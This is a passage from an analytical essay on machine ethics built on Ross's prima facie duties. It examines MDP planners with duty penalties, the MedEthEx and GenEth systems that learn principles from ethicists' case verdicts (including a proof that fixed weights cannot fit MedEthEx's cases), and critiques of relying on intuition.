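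For prima facie duties, Stojanovski and colleagues count only the harm of neglect. They define a duty as a set of obligatory state-action pairs, for example "in heavy traffic, drive slowly". In a state that the duty covers, any other action neglects it and causes one unit of harm. Performing the duty earns no credit and doesn't undo earlier neglect. They argue that scoring neglect is enough because fulfilment is its mirror image. This is true only if every policy encounters the same number of occasions for the duty, and the robot that refuses all requests encounters none.

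Attaching duties to actions handles the case of the patient in the corridor and doesn't penalize the robot for a faulty lift. The planner also always returns a policy, since some policy always causes the least harm. The main weakness is that all values count equally, so the planner can't represent what Ross called stringency. Stojanovski and colleagues leave ranked values to future work. In Ross's own case of the trivial appointment and the serious accident, keeping the promise and helping the victims each neglect one duty. The two acts tie on harm and neither earns credit for good, so the task reward decides, and the machine keeps the appointment if its task is to arrive on time.

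Stojanovski and colleagues tested the model on three journeys through the same city that Svegliato and colleagues used. One duty required low speed in heavy traffic. It reduced the value from the start of the three journeys by 15.47%, 15.98% and 22.46% compared with the best amoral policy. The other duty, which required normal or high speed in light traffic, caused no loss on its own and left all three figures unchanged when added to the first. From these results and similar ones for the other two ethical theories, Stojanovski and colleagues concluded that one general model can reproduce the trends in the earlier work. But the duties differ slightly from the earlier ones, because the earlier duty of careful operation rules out high speed in any traffic, whereas here high speed in light traffic fulfils a duty.

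### Whose interests count

A list of duties also determines whom the machine takes into account. Nashed and colleagues call this group the moral community and point out that designers who work with duties usually define it only implicitly. A duty to tell the truth covers only those who can communicate. A duty to stay in lane protects passengers and other motorists but may do little for cyclists, construction workers or an ambulance that needs to get through.

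They classify systems by how many members of the community the designer has modelled individually, with a set of possible states and a measure of welfare for each. An inclusive system models every member, a selective one models some, and an exclusive one models none. The self-driving car with two duties is exclusive. Fidelity can be defined with a list of names and deadlines, but beneficence and justice require some account of how people are faring, so a designer who wants to include those duties will probably need at least a selective system.

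Modeling individuals makes it harder to forget someone, but the models take more work to build and more computation to use. Nashed and colleagues limit the computation by keeping each member's model separate and linking it to the machine's state by probabilities, which avoids one enormous joint state. With four other vehicles and about 100 states in each model, their planner produced policies in under a second. Deciding who belongs in the community is harder to automate. Nashed and colleagues recommend meeting with the people affected and think crowdsourced moral surveys are too general for a particular application. Svegliato and colleagues add that developers should document what they left out, for example by noting in a car's owner's manual that its ethical framework considers pedestrians but not wildlife.

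### Rewriting Ross for AI agents

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) also had to choose which duties to include in *Deep Value Benchmark*, which tests whether a language model that sees a user's past choices picks up the value behind them or only a surface feature, such as formal wording. Nine models released by April 2025 followed the value in 30% of trials. The benchmark's values include six of Ross's duties, which they rewrote for AI agents.

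The benchmark redefines fidelity as being honest and truthful, without mentioning promises, from which Ross derived honesty. Reparation becomes correcting past errors. In one scenario, a legal analysis tool finds and fixes its earlier mistakes, which is good quality control but need not involve anyone the tool has wronged. Justice becomes attention to how benefits and harms are distributed, without reference to merit. The benchmark leaves out gratitude because it was unclear what a grateful assistant should do and the trial scenarios came out badly.

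The new definitions are easy to apply. In a test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people correctly matched pairs of options to the values and surface features behind them in 98% of trials. Planning with the definitions would also take little computation, since a machine that owes only honesty has no open promises to track. However, the definitions leave out most of the duties owed to particular people because of past dealings, which were Ross's main evidence against Moore. A designer could keep gratitude by giving it a concrete meaning. For instance, if a porter frees the robot from a lift, the robot could give priority to her next request.

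### Signs of a bad specification

Smooth operation is a duty that never binds. Driving slowly on a quiet road also wastes time, so the task reward already rules it out on any road of ordinary length. Stojanovski and colleagues' results show the same for their version of the duty. A designer can check whether a duty binds by deleting it and planning again to see if the policy ever changes. A duty that never binds may still be worth keeping in case the task changes, for example if a reward for saving fuel makes low speeds attractive, but until then the car effectively has one duty.

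Another check is to compare two rules that should produce the same behaviour. In their version of divine command theory, Stojanovski and colleagues describe a rule that forbids normal or high speed in heavy traffic. It should have the same cost as the duty to drive slowly there, but they report a cost of zero, probably because their program used the original category from Svegliato and colleagues, which covers only normal speed. On its own, a rule against that category stops the car from passing a crowd at the speed limit but lets it pass at ten miles per hour over the limit.

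It can be right to penalise one act under two duties. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, a defence of Ross's theory, explains that for Ross a lie is normally wrong both because it breaks an implicit promise to be truthful and because it injures the person deceived. Penalties of 3 for fidelity and 2 for non-maleficence would reflect this. If the designer also lists honesty, with a penalty of 4, the total for the same lie rises from 5 to 9, though the lie is no worse. The designer should therefore list either a derived duty, such as honesty, or the basic duties behind it, but not both. The basic duties are safer because they handle exceptions. In the card game Cheat, players have to lie, and doing so breaks no promise and injures nobody. A robot with a separate duty of honesty would still incur a penalty for these lies. Justice and beneficence need similar care, since Ross came to treat justice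 as part of beneficence.

The hardest fault to notice is leaving a promise out of the state. If the state contains only the robot's location and load, the planner applies no penalty when a promised delivery is late, and the expected penalty stays within the tolerance. Checking the policy against the model won't reveal this, because the promise is missing from the model too. The designer can instead write out two histories that differ only in whether the robot made the promise, and see whether they end in the same state. If they do, the robot will then act the same way whether or not it made the promise.

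## Learning how duties trade off: the MedEthEx medical advisor

After listing the duties and defining when a machine neglects each one, a designer still has to decide how much each duty counts against the others. Ross gives no numbers, and asking ethicists for them directly is unlikely to work well, since few people could say whether an injury is three or five times as bad as a broken promise. People are often much surer about what someone should do in a particular case, so a designer can collect their judgments about cases and look for a rule that reproduces them.

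In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argues for this approach. She thinks it is easy to find a counterexample to any theory with a single absolute duty. She thinks Ross's theory does better because its defenders can amend the duties or add new ones to explain ethicists' intuitions. Its main problem is that it has no decision procedure for cases where the duties conflict, and she suggests learning one by generalizing from the correct answers in particular cases.

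She tried this with the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen in a program called MedEthEx. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) want an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with expert intuition, and they think Ross's theory can fail on all four counts. Their worry about relying on intuition is fair, because anyone can defend a convenient choice by calling the duty behind it the weightiest. Their charge of inconsistency, that one duty can make an act right while another makes it wrong, is weaker. Ross would call the act prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another, which is not a contradiction.

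Their method follows John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. They use a program to extract a general principle from cases on which ethicists agree, then test the principle on further cases and revise it if it gives a wrong answer. Ross was more certain of general principles than of verdicts on particular acts, but he was certain only of the duties themselves, not of their relative weight. It is therefore natural to look to verdicts on cases for the weights.

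### A patient refuses treatment

MedEthEx advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses the treatment a health worker has recommended. The worker can either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx takes its duties from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which adds respect for autonomy to three of Ross's duties, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. MedEthEx uses all of these except justice. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* lists the freedom to fit the duties to a field, such as medicine or journalism, as an advantage of Ross's approach. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because they thought ethicists agreed more often there than in other applied fields.

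A refusal is fully autonomous if it meets three conditions. The patient must understand the medical situation and what is likely to happen without treatment. The patient must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears. Each of the two actions then gets a score for each duty:

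| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | likely to prevent severe harm | likely to improve the patient's life significantly | accepts a fully autonomous refusal |
| +1 | likely to prevent some harm | likely to improve it somewhat | accepts a refusal that is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | neither causes nor prevents harm | neither action improves it | not used |
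| −1 | likely to cause some preventable harm | the other action would have improved it somewhat | tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | likely to cause severe preventable harm | the other action would have improved it significantly | not used |

Respect for autonomy never scores 0 or −2, because the dilemma always involves autonomy but nobody forces treatment on the patient.

The two actions get equal and opposite scores for harm and for benefit. For example, if trying again would prevent severe harm, it scores +2 on non-maleficence and accepting the refusal scores −2. Cases therefore differ in only three ways: whether the refusal is fully autonomous, how much harm is at stake (none, some or severe), and how much the treatment would improve the patient's life (not at all, somewhat or significantly). That gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases.

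Health workers who consult MedEthEx answer questions about the patient, and the program converts their answers into scores, so they don't have to know the scales. Anderson and colleagues started with an advisor rather than a machine that acts on its own because a person can supply the facts and take over when ethicists disagree about the answer. Susan Leigh Anderson adds that a machine following moral principles itself would have to determine whether its own interests count, which isn't necessary for an advisor to humans.

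### The four training cases

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 cases:

- **Antibiotic.** A patient with an infection that will probably kill him refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it. His religion has long forbidden him to take medicine. The refusal is fully autonomous, so the health worker should accept it.
- **Symptom relief.** A patient with a virus that has to run its course refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The refusal is not fully autonomous, but too little is at stake to justify challenging it.
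- **Chemotherapy.** A patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The health worker should try again.
- **Surgery.** A patient has a large noncancerous growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery, and his doctor believes that depression is the reason. The doctor should try again, because surgery could greatly improve his life.

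Each case reduces to three differentials, one per duty, found by subtracting the worse action's score from the better action's. A differential is positive if the better action satisfies that duty more than the worse action does, and negative if it satisfies it less. In the antibiotic case, accepting is the better action. It scores −2 on non-maleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1, so the differentials are −4, −4 and 3.

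| Case | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Symptom relief | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Surgery | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The scoring of the antibiotic case is questionable. Trying again to persuade the patient gets +2 on non-maleficence, meaning it would probably prevent severe harm, but a patient with long-standing religious objections will probably refuse again. An MDP planner could treat this more realistically by including the probability that he changes his mind in the transition function.

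### Raising the lower bounds

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. It learns a rule for when one action "supersedes" another, meaning that the first is ethically preferable to the second. Anderson and colleagues chose this technique because nobody knows in advance how duties are related, such as whether their order of importance is transitive. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) add two advantages over statistical machine learning. Inductive logic programming can generalize from few examples, which is useful because examples are scarce in ethics, and people can read the rules it produces.

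Every verdict supplies two examples. If accepting supersedes trying again, then trying again does not supersede accepting, so swapping the actions turns each positive example into a negative one. The swap also changes the sign of every differential. In the order non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the four negative examples are:

- Antibiotic reversed: (4, 4, −3)
- Symptom relief reversed: (0, 2, −2)
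- Chemotherapy reversed: (−2, −2, 2)
- Surgery reversed: (0, −4, 2)

A learned rule consists of one or more clauses, each setting a lower bound on each of the three differentials. One action supersedes another if its differentials meet all the bounds in at least one clause. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), which presents a later system for other domains, gives the clearest account of the search. The program starts with a single clause whose bounds are as low as possible, here −4. Under this clause every action supersedes every other, so it covers every example, including the negative ones. The program then raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative examples. If some positive examples remain uncovered, it adds another clause with minimum bounds and raises those until the clause covers no negative examples but still covers at least one of the remaining positive ones. It repeats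 this step until the clauses cover every positive example.

From the four cases, MedEthEx learned four clauses. In this table, "any" stands for a bound of −4, which every possible differential meets:

| Learned from | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | New cases covered, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any | any | 3 | 9 |
| Symptom relief | −1 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
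| Chemotherapy | 1 | any | −2 | 6 |
| Surgery | any | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The antibiotic clause needs only one bound, because no negative example has an autonomy differential above 2. The symptom-relief clause needs three. Its bound on non-maleficence excludes the reversed chemotherapy case, its bound on beneficence excludes the reversed surgery case, and its bound on autonomy excludes the other two negative examples. In the chemotherapy clause, the bound on non-maleficence excludes every negative example except the reversed antibiotic case, which the bound on autonomy excludes. The surgery clause works the same way, with beneficence in place of non-maleficence.

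### The principle in plain language

Anderson and colleagues translate the clauses into a principle for health workers: challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Otherwise, accept it. The principle therefore accepts the refusal in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous. In the other nine, the advice depends on the stakes:

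| Harm at stake | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept | accept | try again |
| Some | try again | try again | try again |
| Severe | try again | try again | try again |

MedEthEx gets 18 correct answers from four verdicts, but most of the other 14 answers require very little learning. If a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably be fatal, the worker should also accept one with less at stake. This settles the eight other cases of fully autonomous refusal. The remaining verdicts settle four more cases in a similar way, because the better action stays better when a duty favours it more strongly. In the last two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some or severe harm without otherwise improving the patient's life.

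Those two cases bear on Anderson and colleagues' claim that the principle supports Ross's view that non-maleficence is weightier than beneficence. Under the principle, any harm justifies a challenge, whereas a loss of benefit must be large to justify one. But of the two training cases in which the worker should try again, only the chemotherapy case involves any harm, and some benefit is at stake there as well. The program could have attributed the verdict to both together, but it attributed it to harm alone because it is designed to produce clauses that constrain as few duties as possible. The resulting advice may well be right, since a small preventable harm seems a good enough reason for one more conversation, but the evidence for it is the ethicists' agreement with the two extra answers, not the training cases.

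That agreement also comes from a narrow group. Anderson and colleagues took the correct answers from *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist, evidently Susan Leigh Anderson. They say her views reflect a general consensus, but they report no survey of other ethicists. The same sources supplied both the training verdicts and the answers used to check the principle. The check therefore shows that the clauses capture one coherent set of judgements, but it can't show whether ethicists outside the project would make the same ones.

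### Why no fixed weights fit

A simpler method would give each duty a fixed weight, multiply each differential by its duty's weight, and choose the action with the higher total. One of the team's earlier, simpler programs, Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, needed no weights for duties because it counted only pleasure. For each person, it multiplied a pleasure score from −2 to 2 by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, then added up the results.

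Their next program, W.D., used Ross's prima facie duties and probably did have numerical weights. According to Tolmeijer's survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), the user entered how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and W.D. picked the action with the highest weighted sum. Dyoub and colleagues instead attribute the weighted sum to MedEthEx and say that W.D. used inductive logic programming. Tolmeijer's account of W.D. seems more reliable, because Dyoub and colleagues' description of MedEthEx conflicts with the program's own documentation, in which MedEthEx tests each action against the learned clauses.

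Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. They cite their own earlier paper for this and give no derivation, but the four training cases are enough to prove it.

Write a, n and b for the weights of autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. The better action must have the higher total, so the weighted sum of the differentials must be positive in every case:

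| Case | Requirement | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 3a − 4n − 4b > 0 | 3a > 4(n + b) |
| Symptom relief | 2a − 2b > 0 | a > b |
| Chemotherapy | 2n + 2b − 2a > 0 | n + b > a |
| Surgery | 4b − 2a > 0 | 2b > a |

Multiplying the chemotherapy requirement by 4 gives 4(n + b) > 4a. Combined with the antibiotic requirement, this gives

3a > 4(n + b) > 4a

so 3a > 4a, which is true only if a is negative. But the symptom-relief and surgery requirements together give 2b > a > b. It follows that 2b > b, so b is positive, and a is larger than b, so a is positive too. No number is both positive and negative, so no fixed weights produce all four verdicts. The proof doesn't assume that the weights are positive, so letting a duty count against the action that satisfies it would not help.

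Weights of 3 for autonomy and 2 for each of the other duties give the right answer for symptom relief, chemotherapy and surgery. They give the wrong answer in the antibiotic case, where autonomy contributes 9 towards accepting the patient's refusal and the medical duties contribute 16 towards challenging it. Raising the weight of autonomy to 6 corrects this, because autonomy then contributes 18, but it makes the chemotherapy answer wrong, with 12 for accepting the refusal and 8 for challenging it. The medical differentials are twice as large in the antibiotic case as in the chemotherapy case, while the autonomy differential grows only from 2 to 3. Fixed weights that favor challenging the chemotherapy refusal therefore favor challenging the antibiotic refusal even more strongly, but the ethicists would challenge only the chemotherapy refusal.

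There is also a quick way to confirm the result. Take two copies of the antibiotic case, two of symptom relief, four of chemotherapy and one of surgery, and add up the differentials for each duty:

- Non-maleficence: −8 + 0 + 8 + 0 = 0
- Beneficence: −8 − 4 + 8 + 4 = 0
- Autonomy: 6 + 4 − 8 − 2 = 0

No choice of weights makes every verdict correct, because the weighted total of these nine cases would then have to be positive, and it is zero whatever the weights.

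The result depends on the scoring scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, with everything else unchanged, weights of 3 for autonomy, 4 for non-maleficence and 2 for beneficence would produce all 18 verdicts. The ethicists' judgements therefore rule out fixed weights only on a scale where a fully autonomous refusal counts for just one point more than a partly autonomous one. Anderson and colleagues don't defend that spacing, and nothing in the four cases supports it. The clauses avoid the problem because they compare each duty with its own thresholds, so only the order of the scores on each duty matters, not their spacing.

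A planner's weights have to fit the scale they are applied to. A designer who reuses the MedEthEx scores and assigns a constant penalty per point of violation will get at least one of the four verdicts wrong. The penalty function φ is more flexible because it can assign different penalties to the same duty in different states. Other ways of learning weights do not reduce everything to one sum. For example, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit represent moral reasons and their strengths as weighted graphs of arguments, and learn from cases with known verdicts.

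### Outside the 18 cases

Preventing harm and doing good never conflict in the MedEthEx dilemma, because each either favours trying again or has no bearing on the choice. The clauses become inconsistent when the two do conflict. Suppose that a patient is equally willing to accept either of two treatments. Treatment A would prevent some harm that treatment B would allow, while B would improve the patient's life significantly and A would not. The differentials for A over B are 2, −4 and 0, which satisfy the chemotherapy clause. The differentials for B over A are −2, 4 and 0, which satisfy the surgery clause. Each treatment is therefore ethically preferable to the other, which is the kind of inconsistency that Anderson and colleagues wanted to remove from Ross's theory.

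Anderson and colleagues would not regard this as a fatal objection. The range of scores allows 729 combinations of differentials, and they treat the learned clauses as a provisional guess about the combinations that no training case has tested. A verdict on the two treatments would be a new training case, and the program would modify the clauses to fit it. But the example shows that a principle learned from one kind of dilemma can fail in another that involves exactly the same duties. The team planned to test whether the principle worked in other dilemmas, and to see whether bioethicists agreed enough about justice to add it as a duty.

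Within the original dilemma, no amount of harm or benefit on the scale can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal under the principle. Ross held that no duty always takes precedence, but the two views are compatible as long as only the patient bears the consequences. The non-maleficence scale counts only harm to the patient. If the man who refused the antibiotic could infect other people on his ward, the program would give the same advice, because it has no input for the danger to them.

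The program also treats each refusal as a separate decision. Suppose the health worker tries again and the cancer patient refuses for the same reason. The scores are unchanged, so the program advises trying again, however many times he refuses. At some point further attempts become harassment, but the program doesn't count them. A planner could record the number of attempts in the state and increase the penalty for disrespecting autonomy with each one.

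EthEl, a later system from the same researchers, did take time into account. As Tolmeijer describes it, EthEl monitors whether elderly patients take their medicine. A human overseer enters when the patient should take a dose, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours the harm would take to reach its maximum. This lets the system respond to a refusal differently as the danger grows.

MedEthEx leaves the most difficult judgement to the user, who has to decide whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. In the surgery case, the advice depends on the doctor's belief that depression explains the patient's decision. If the patient has simply come to terms with his face, the refusal is fully autonomous and the doctor should accept it. Two doctors who agree about the principle could therefore receive opposite advice about the same patient. MedEthEx's questions may help them notice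 where they disagree, but the principle's clauses can't settle which doctor has understood the patient correctly.

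## Learning principles in other domains: GenEth

MedEthEx could learn only about the three duties its designers gave it, scored on ranges they fixed in advance. Anderson and Anderson removed both restrictions in GenEth, which they published in 2014 and expanded in a 2018 journal article. An ethicist can use GenEth to work out a principle for any kind of choice between two actions. The program starts with no duties and adds them as the ethicist enters cases.

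### Adding duties when cases conflict

The ethicist describes each case by its ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and scores how strongly each action shows them. GenEth infers a duty to maximise each feature that the better action has and to minimise each feature that the worse action has. Each case then becomes a list of duty differentials, as in MedEthEx.

Two cases contradict each other when they have the same scores but opposite verdicts. Anderson and Anderson hold that an action can't be right in one case and wrong in another unless the cases differ in some ethically relevant way. The ethicist therefore has to withdraw a verdict or identify the difference, which may be a new feature or a greater degree of an existing one.

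Suppose ethicists think an automated car should take over from a driver who is far above the speed limit, but not from one who is slightly above it. If speeding has only one level, these two cases contradict each other, and adding a second level removes the contradiction. More levels won't help if two drivers are equally far above the limit, but the car should leave one in control because that driver is taking a passenger to hospital. The ethicists then have to add a feature, such as preventing imminent harm to people.

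GenEth can detect a contradiction, but it can't check whether the difference the ethicist offers is a good one. Someone determined to keep a biased verdict could always invent a feature to justify it.

### The assisted-driving cases

Anderson and Anderson's main example concerns a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. The car's automated control can take over or leave the driver in charge. There are five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. These are the six training cases, with the differentials for the better action:

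| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of lane with nothing ahead | take over | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with another vehicle too close behind | take over | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
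| 5. Driver is far above the limit for no apparent reason | take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and hasn't braked | take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth learns in the same way as MedEthEx, raising lower bounds until no clause covers the reversal of a training case.

In Case 1, the ethicist enters only the first three features, with scores from −1 to 1, so differentials run from −2 to 2. GenEth starts with one clause whose bounds are all −2, so it covers every possible case. The case is (0, 0, 2) and its reversal is (0, 0, −2). Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 excludes the reversal and keeps the case.

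**Case 2** is (0, 2, −2), and its reversal is (0, −2, 2). The existing clause covers the reversal, so GenEth excludes it by raising that clause's bound on lane-keeping to −1. The clause still doesn't cover case 2, because the case's autonomy differential is too low. GenEth therefore adds a second clause and raises its bound on lane-keeping to 1, because a bound of 0 would cover the reversal of case 1.

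**Case 4.** Case 3 introduces the last two features but fits the existing clauses. Case 4 needs wider ranges for collision and harm, whose differentials now run from −4 to 4. Its reversal, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), satisfies the first clause, so GenEth raises that clause's bound on harm to −3. Neither clause covers case 4 itself, so GenEth adds a third, which requires a collision differential of at least 1.

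| After case | Learned principle |
|---|---|
| 1 | autonomy ≥ −1 |
| 2 | (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1 |
| 4 | (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3) or lane ≥ 1 or collision ≥ 1 |

The third clause is an odd lesson to draw from case 4, because braking there endangers the driver's life, while the clause refers only to the collision, which Anderson and Anderson interpret as damage to vehicles. A clause requiring a harm differential of at least 1 would have fitted the four cases equally well.

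After all six cases, the principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if its differentials satisfy any of them:

1. lane ≥ 1
2. collision ≥ 1
3. harm ≥ 1
4. speed limit ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
5. lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed limit ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

These numbers are thresholds on differentials, not weights, and GenEth never multiplies or adds them. Under the first clause, an action that keeps the lane better by 2 is preferred no more strongly than one that keeps it better by 1.

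MedEthEx needed thresholds because no fixed weights could reproduce its four training verdicts. Fixed weights are enough for the six driving verdicts. Weights of 2 for lane-keeping and harm and 1 for each of the other duties favour the better action in every case, by 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2 respectively. Further verdicts might rule out fixed weights here too.

The clauses also apply well beyond the cases that produced them. Case 5 involves a driver far above the speed limit, with a speed differential of 4, but the clause it produced requires a differential of only 1. If driving slightly too fast gives a differential of 2, the car will take over from that driver as well. To prevent this, an ethicist would have to enter a verdict on mild speeding.

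### Two actions, each ranked above the other

Suppose a driver swerves out of lane to avoid a child, and the automated control would steer the car back. Taking over is better by 2 on lane keeping but worse by 2 on autonomy and by 4 on imminent harm. Taking over satisfies the first clause, so it is preferable. Leaving the driver in charge has a harm differential of 4, which satisfies the third clause, so it is preferable too.

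This happens whenever lane-keeping, collision and harm favor different actions. Each of the three has a clause that requires a one-point improvement and sets no limit on how much worse the action may be for the other two. For example, the principle can't rank a dented bumper against an injured pedestrian. None of the six training cases contains such a conflict, so GenEth had no example of one to learn from.

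Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, acknowledge that two clauses can favour opposite actions. They say that neither action is then ethically preferable and that the principle gives no ethical justification for choosing between them. That is reasonable when ethicists have considered the conflict and found it evenly balanced, but here nobody has considered it, and the apparent moral tie comes from a gap in the training cases.

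One more verdict would fix only part of the problem. If ethicists say that the car should leave the swerving driver in charge, the smallest change that fits their verdict is to add "harm ≥ −3" to the first clause. This settles the case where taking over is worse on harm by 4, but the two actions are still tied when taking over is worse by 3.

Ranking more than two actions raises a related problem. Anderson and Anderson describe the learned preference as transitive, so that it sorts actions into groups of equal standing, but the five driving clauses don't do this. For example, three actions might differ only in how well they prevent harm, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The fifth clause allows a shortfall of one point, so the action scoring 1 ties with each of the others, but the action scoring 2 beats the one scoring 0. A sorting routine that compares only neighbouring actions could accept the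 order 0, 1, 2 and put the worst action first.

A safer procedure is to discard any action that another outranks, unless each outranks the other. Under the five driving clauses, one-sided preferences can't form a cycle, so at least one action always remains.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, based on Alan Turing's proposal for judging machine intelligence. A machine passes if enough of its answers to ethical dilemmas match ethicists' answers. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on four subjects: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

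Five ethicists each answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the system. A majority agreed with it on every question, and all five did on 17. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Among the other four, 95 of 112 answers (85%) agreed, with individual rates from 75% to 89%.

Seventeen of the questions were also training cases, so the other 11 are the better test of whether the principles generalise. The four outside ethicists gave 44 answers to those 11. If all 17 disagreements fell on the new questions, agreement there would be 61% (27 of 44), and if none did, it would be 100%. The overall figure of 88% is compatible with both.

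The test is still an advance on MedEthEx, which outside ethicists did not check. The most disputed subject was reconsidering a refusal of treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx addresses. Anderson and Anderson reply that this subject is ethically sensitive and that a machine is less likely to work in it. They also expect agreement to rise if the questions identify the relevant features more directly. It probably would, but partly because the ethicists would then know what they were expected to consider.

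### A robot that follows a principle

A learned principle can control a robot directly. Liao and colleagues describe one that looks after an elderly person and has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind the patient to take medicine, engage the patient, warn that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, and look for tasks. It chooses among them as follows:

1. The robot reduces its sensor data and initial instructions to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" or "refused medication".
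2. A decision tree, which a program learned from the project ethicist's examples, converts the perceptions into a score for each action on each of seven duties.
3. The principle, which has ten clauses, sorts the actions, and the robot performs the first one.

In one example, the battery is full and the patient has refused medicine after a reminder. The main contenders differ on four duties:

| Action | Staying ready | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
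|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for tasks | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning ranks first, with the same scores as notifying except that it violates autonomy less. Both rank above looking for tasks under a clause that puts one action ahead of another when it is one point better at preventing harm, even if it is up to two points worse at doing good, and however much it violates autonomy.

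The robot also has a duty to honour commitments, which corresponds to Ross's duty of fidelity. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows a situation in which giving the patient a reminder scores 1 on this duty and every other action scores −1, and the robot gives the reminder.

In Svegliato and colleagues' planner, duties rule out some policies, and the planner uses the task reward to choose among the rest. The eldercare robot, by contrast, has no separate task reward, and even charging its battery is a matter of duty. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, regard this as an advantage because ethical considerations can then lead a robot to help someone as well as stop it from doing harm.

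### What a planner would still need

The robot evaluates only the actions currently available to it. Charging doesn't help the patient immediately, but an uncharged robot can't bring medicine later. The designers account for this with the duty to stay ready, which builds some foresight into the scores. An MDP planner wouldn't need that duty for this purpose, because its transition function already describes how the battery runs down and what the robot can do afterwards.

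However, the clauses don't supply penalties that a planner can add up over time. They can show that one action is better than another in the same situation, but not whether one serious violation is worse than three mild ones at different times.

For the driving cases, a designer could use the fixed weights that fit all six verdicts. The penalty for an action would be the duty's weight multiplied by how far the action falls short of the best possible score. With a weight of 2 for lane-keeping, an action scoring 1 would have no penalty and one scoring −1 would have a penalty of 4. But many other weights also fit the six verdicts. Raising the weight of lane-keeping from 2 to 6 changes none of the verdicts but makes the car take over from the driver who swerved to avoid a child. The designer would need verdicts on such conflicts before trusting any set of weights.

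Another possibility is to remove the outranked actions from every state and let the planner choose among the rest. This needs no penalties, but it turns the duties into absolute rules, and the task reward then breaks every tie. In the example of the child, the car would take whichever remaining action got it to its destination sooner.

Some newer systems have ethicists or users write rules for a planner instead of ranking actions. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model drafts ethical rules from general principles and a description of the planning problem. A person corrects and prioritises the rules, reviews the resulting code, and compares the ethical plan with the one the same planner produces without the rules. This method applies to whole plans from the start, but the user judges the priorities directly rather than deriving them from verdicts on cases.

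Even a complete set of verdicts on pairs of actions would not determine the tolerance, because ethicists who judge one action better than another haven't said how much neglect is acceptable in total.

### Relying on intuition

The most general objection to GenEth is that it reproduces ethicists' intuitions without showing that those intuitions are right. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim argue that intuitions are inconsistent and depend on morally irrelevant details. They add that people build autonomous machines partly because human judgement is unreliable, so it makes little sense to train the machines on that judgement.

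Anderson and Anderson think that long reflection on ethics produces expertise. Hooker and Kim reply that ethicists' intuitions are no better than other people's, but their evidence is weak. As they admit in a footnote, the review they cite is mainly about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs.

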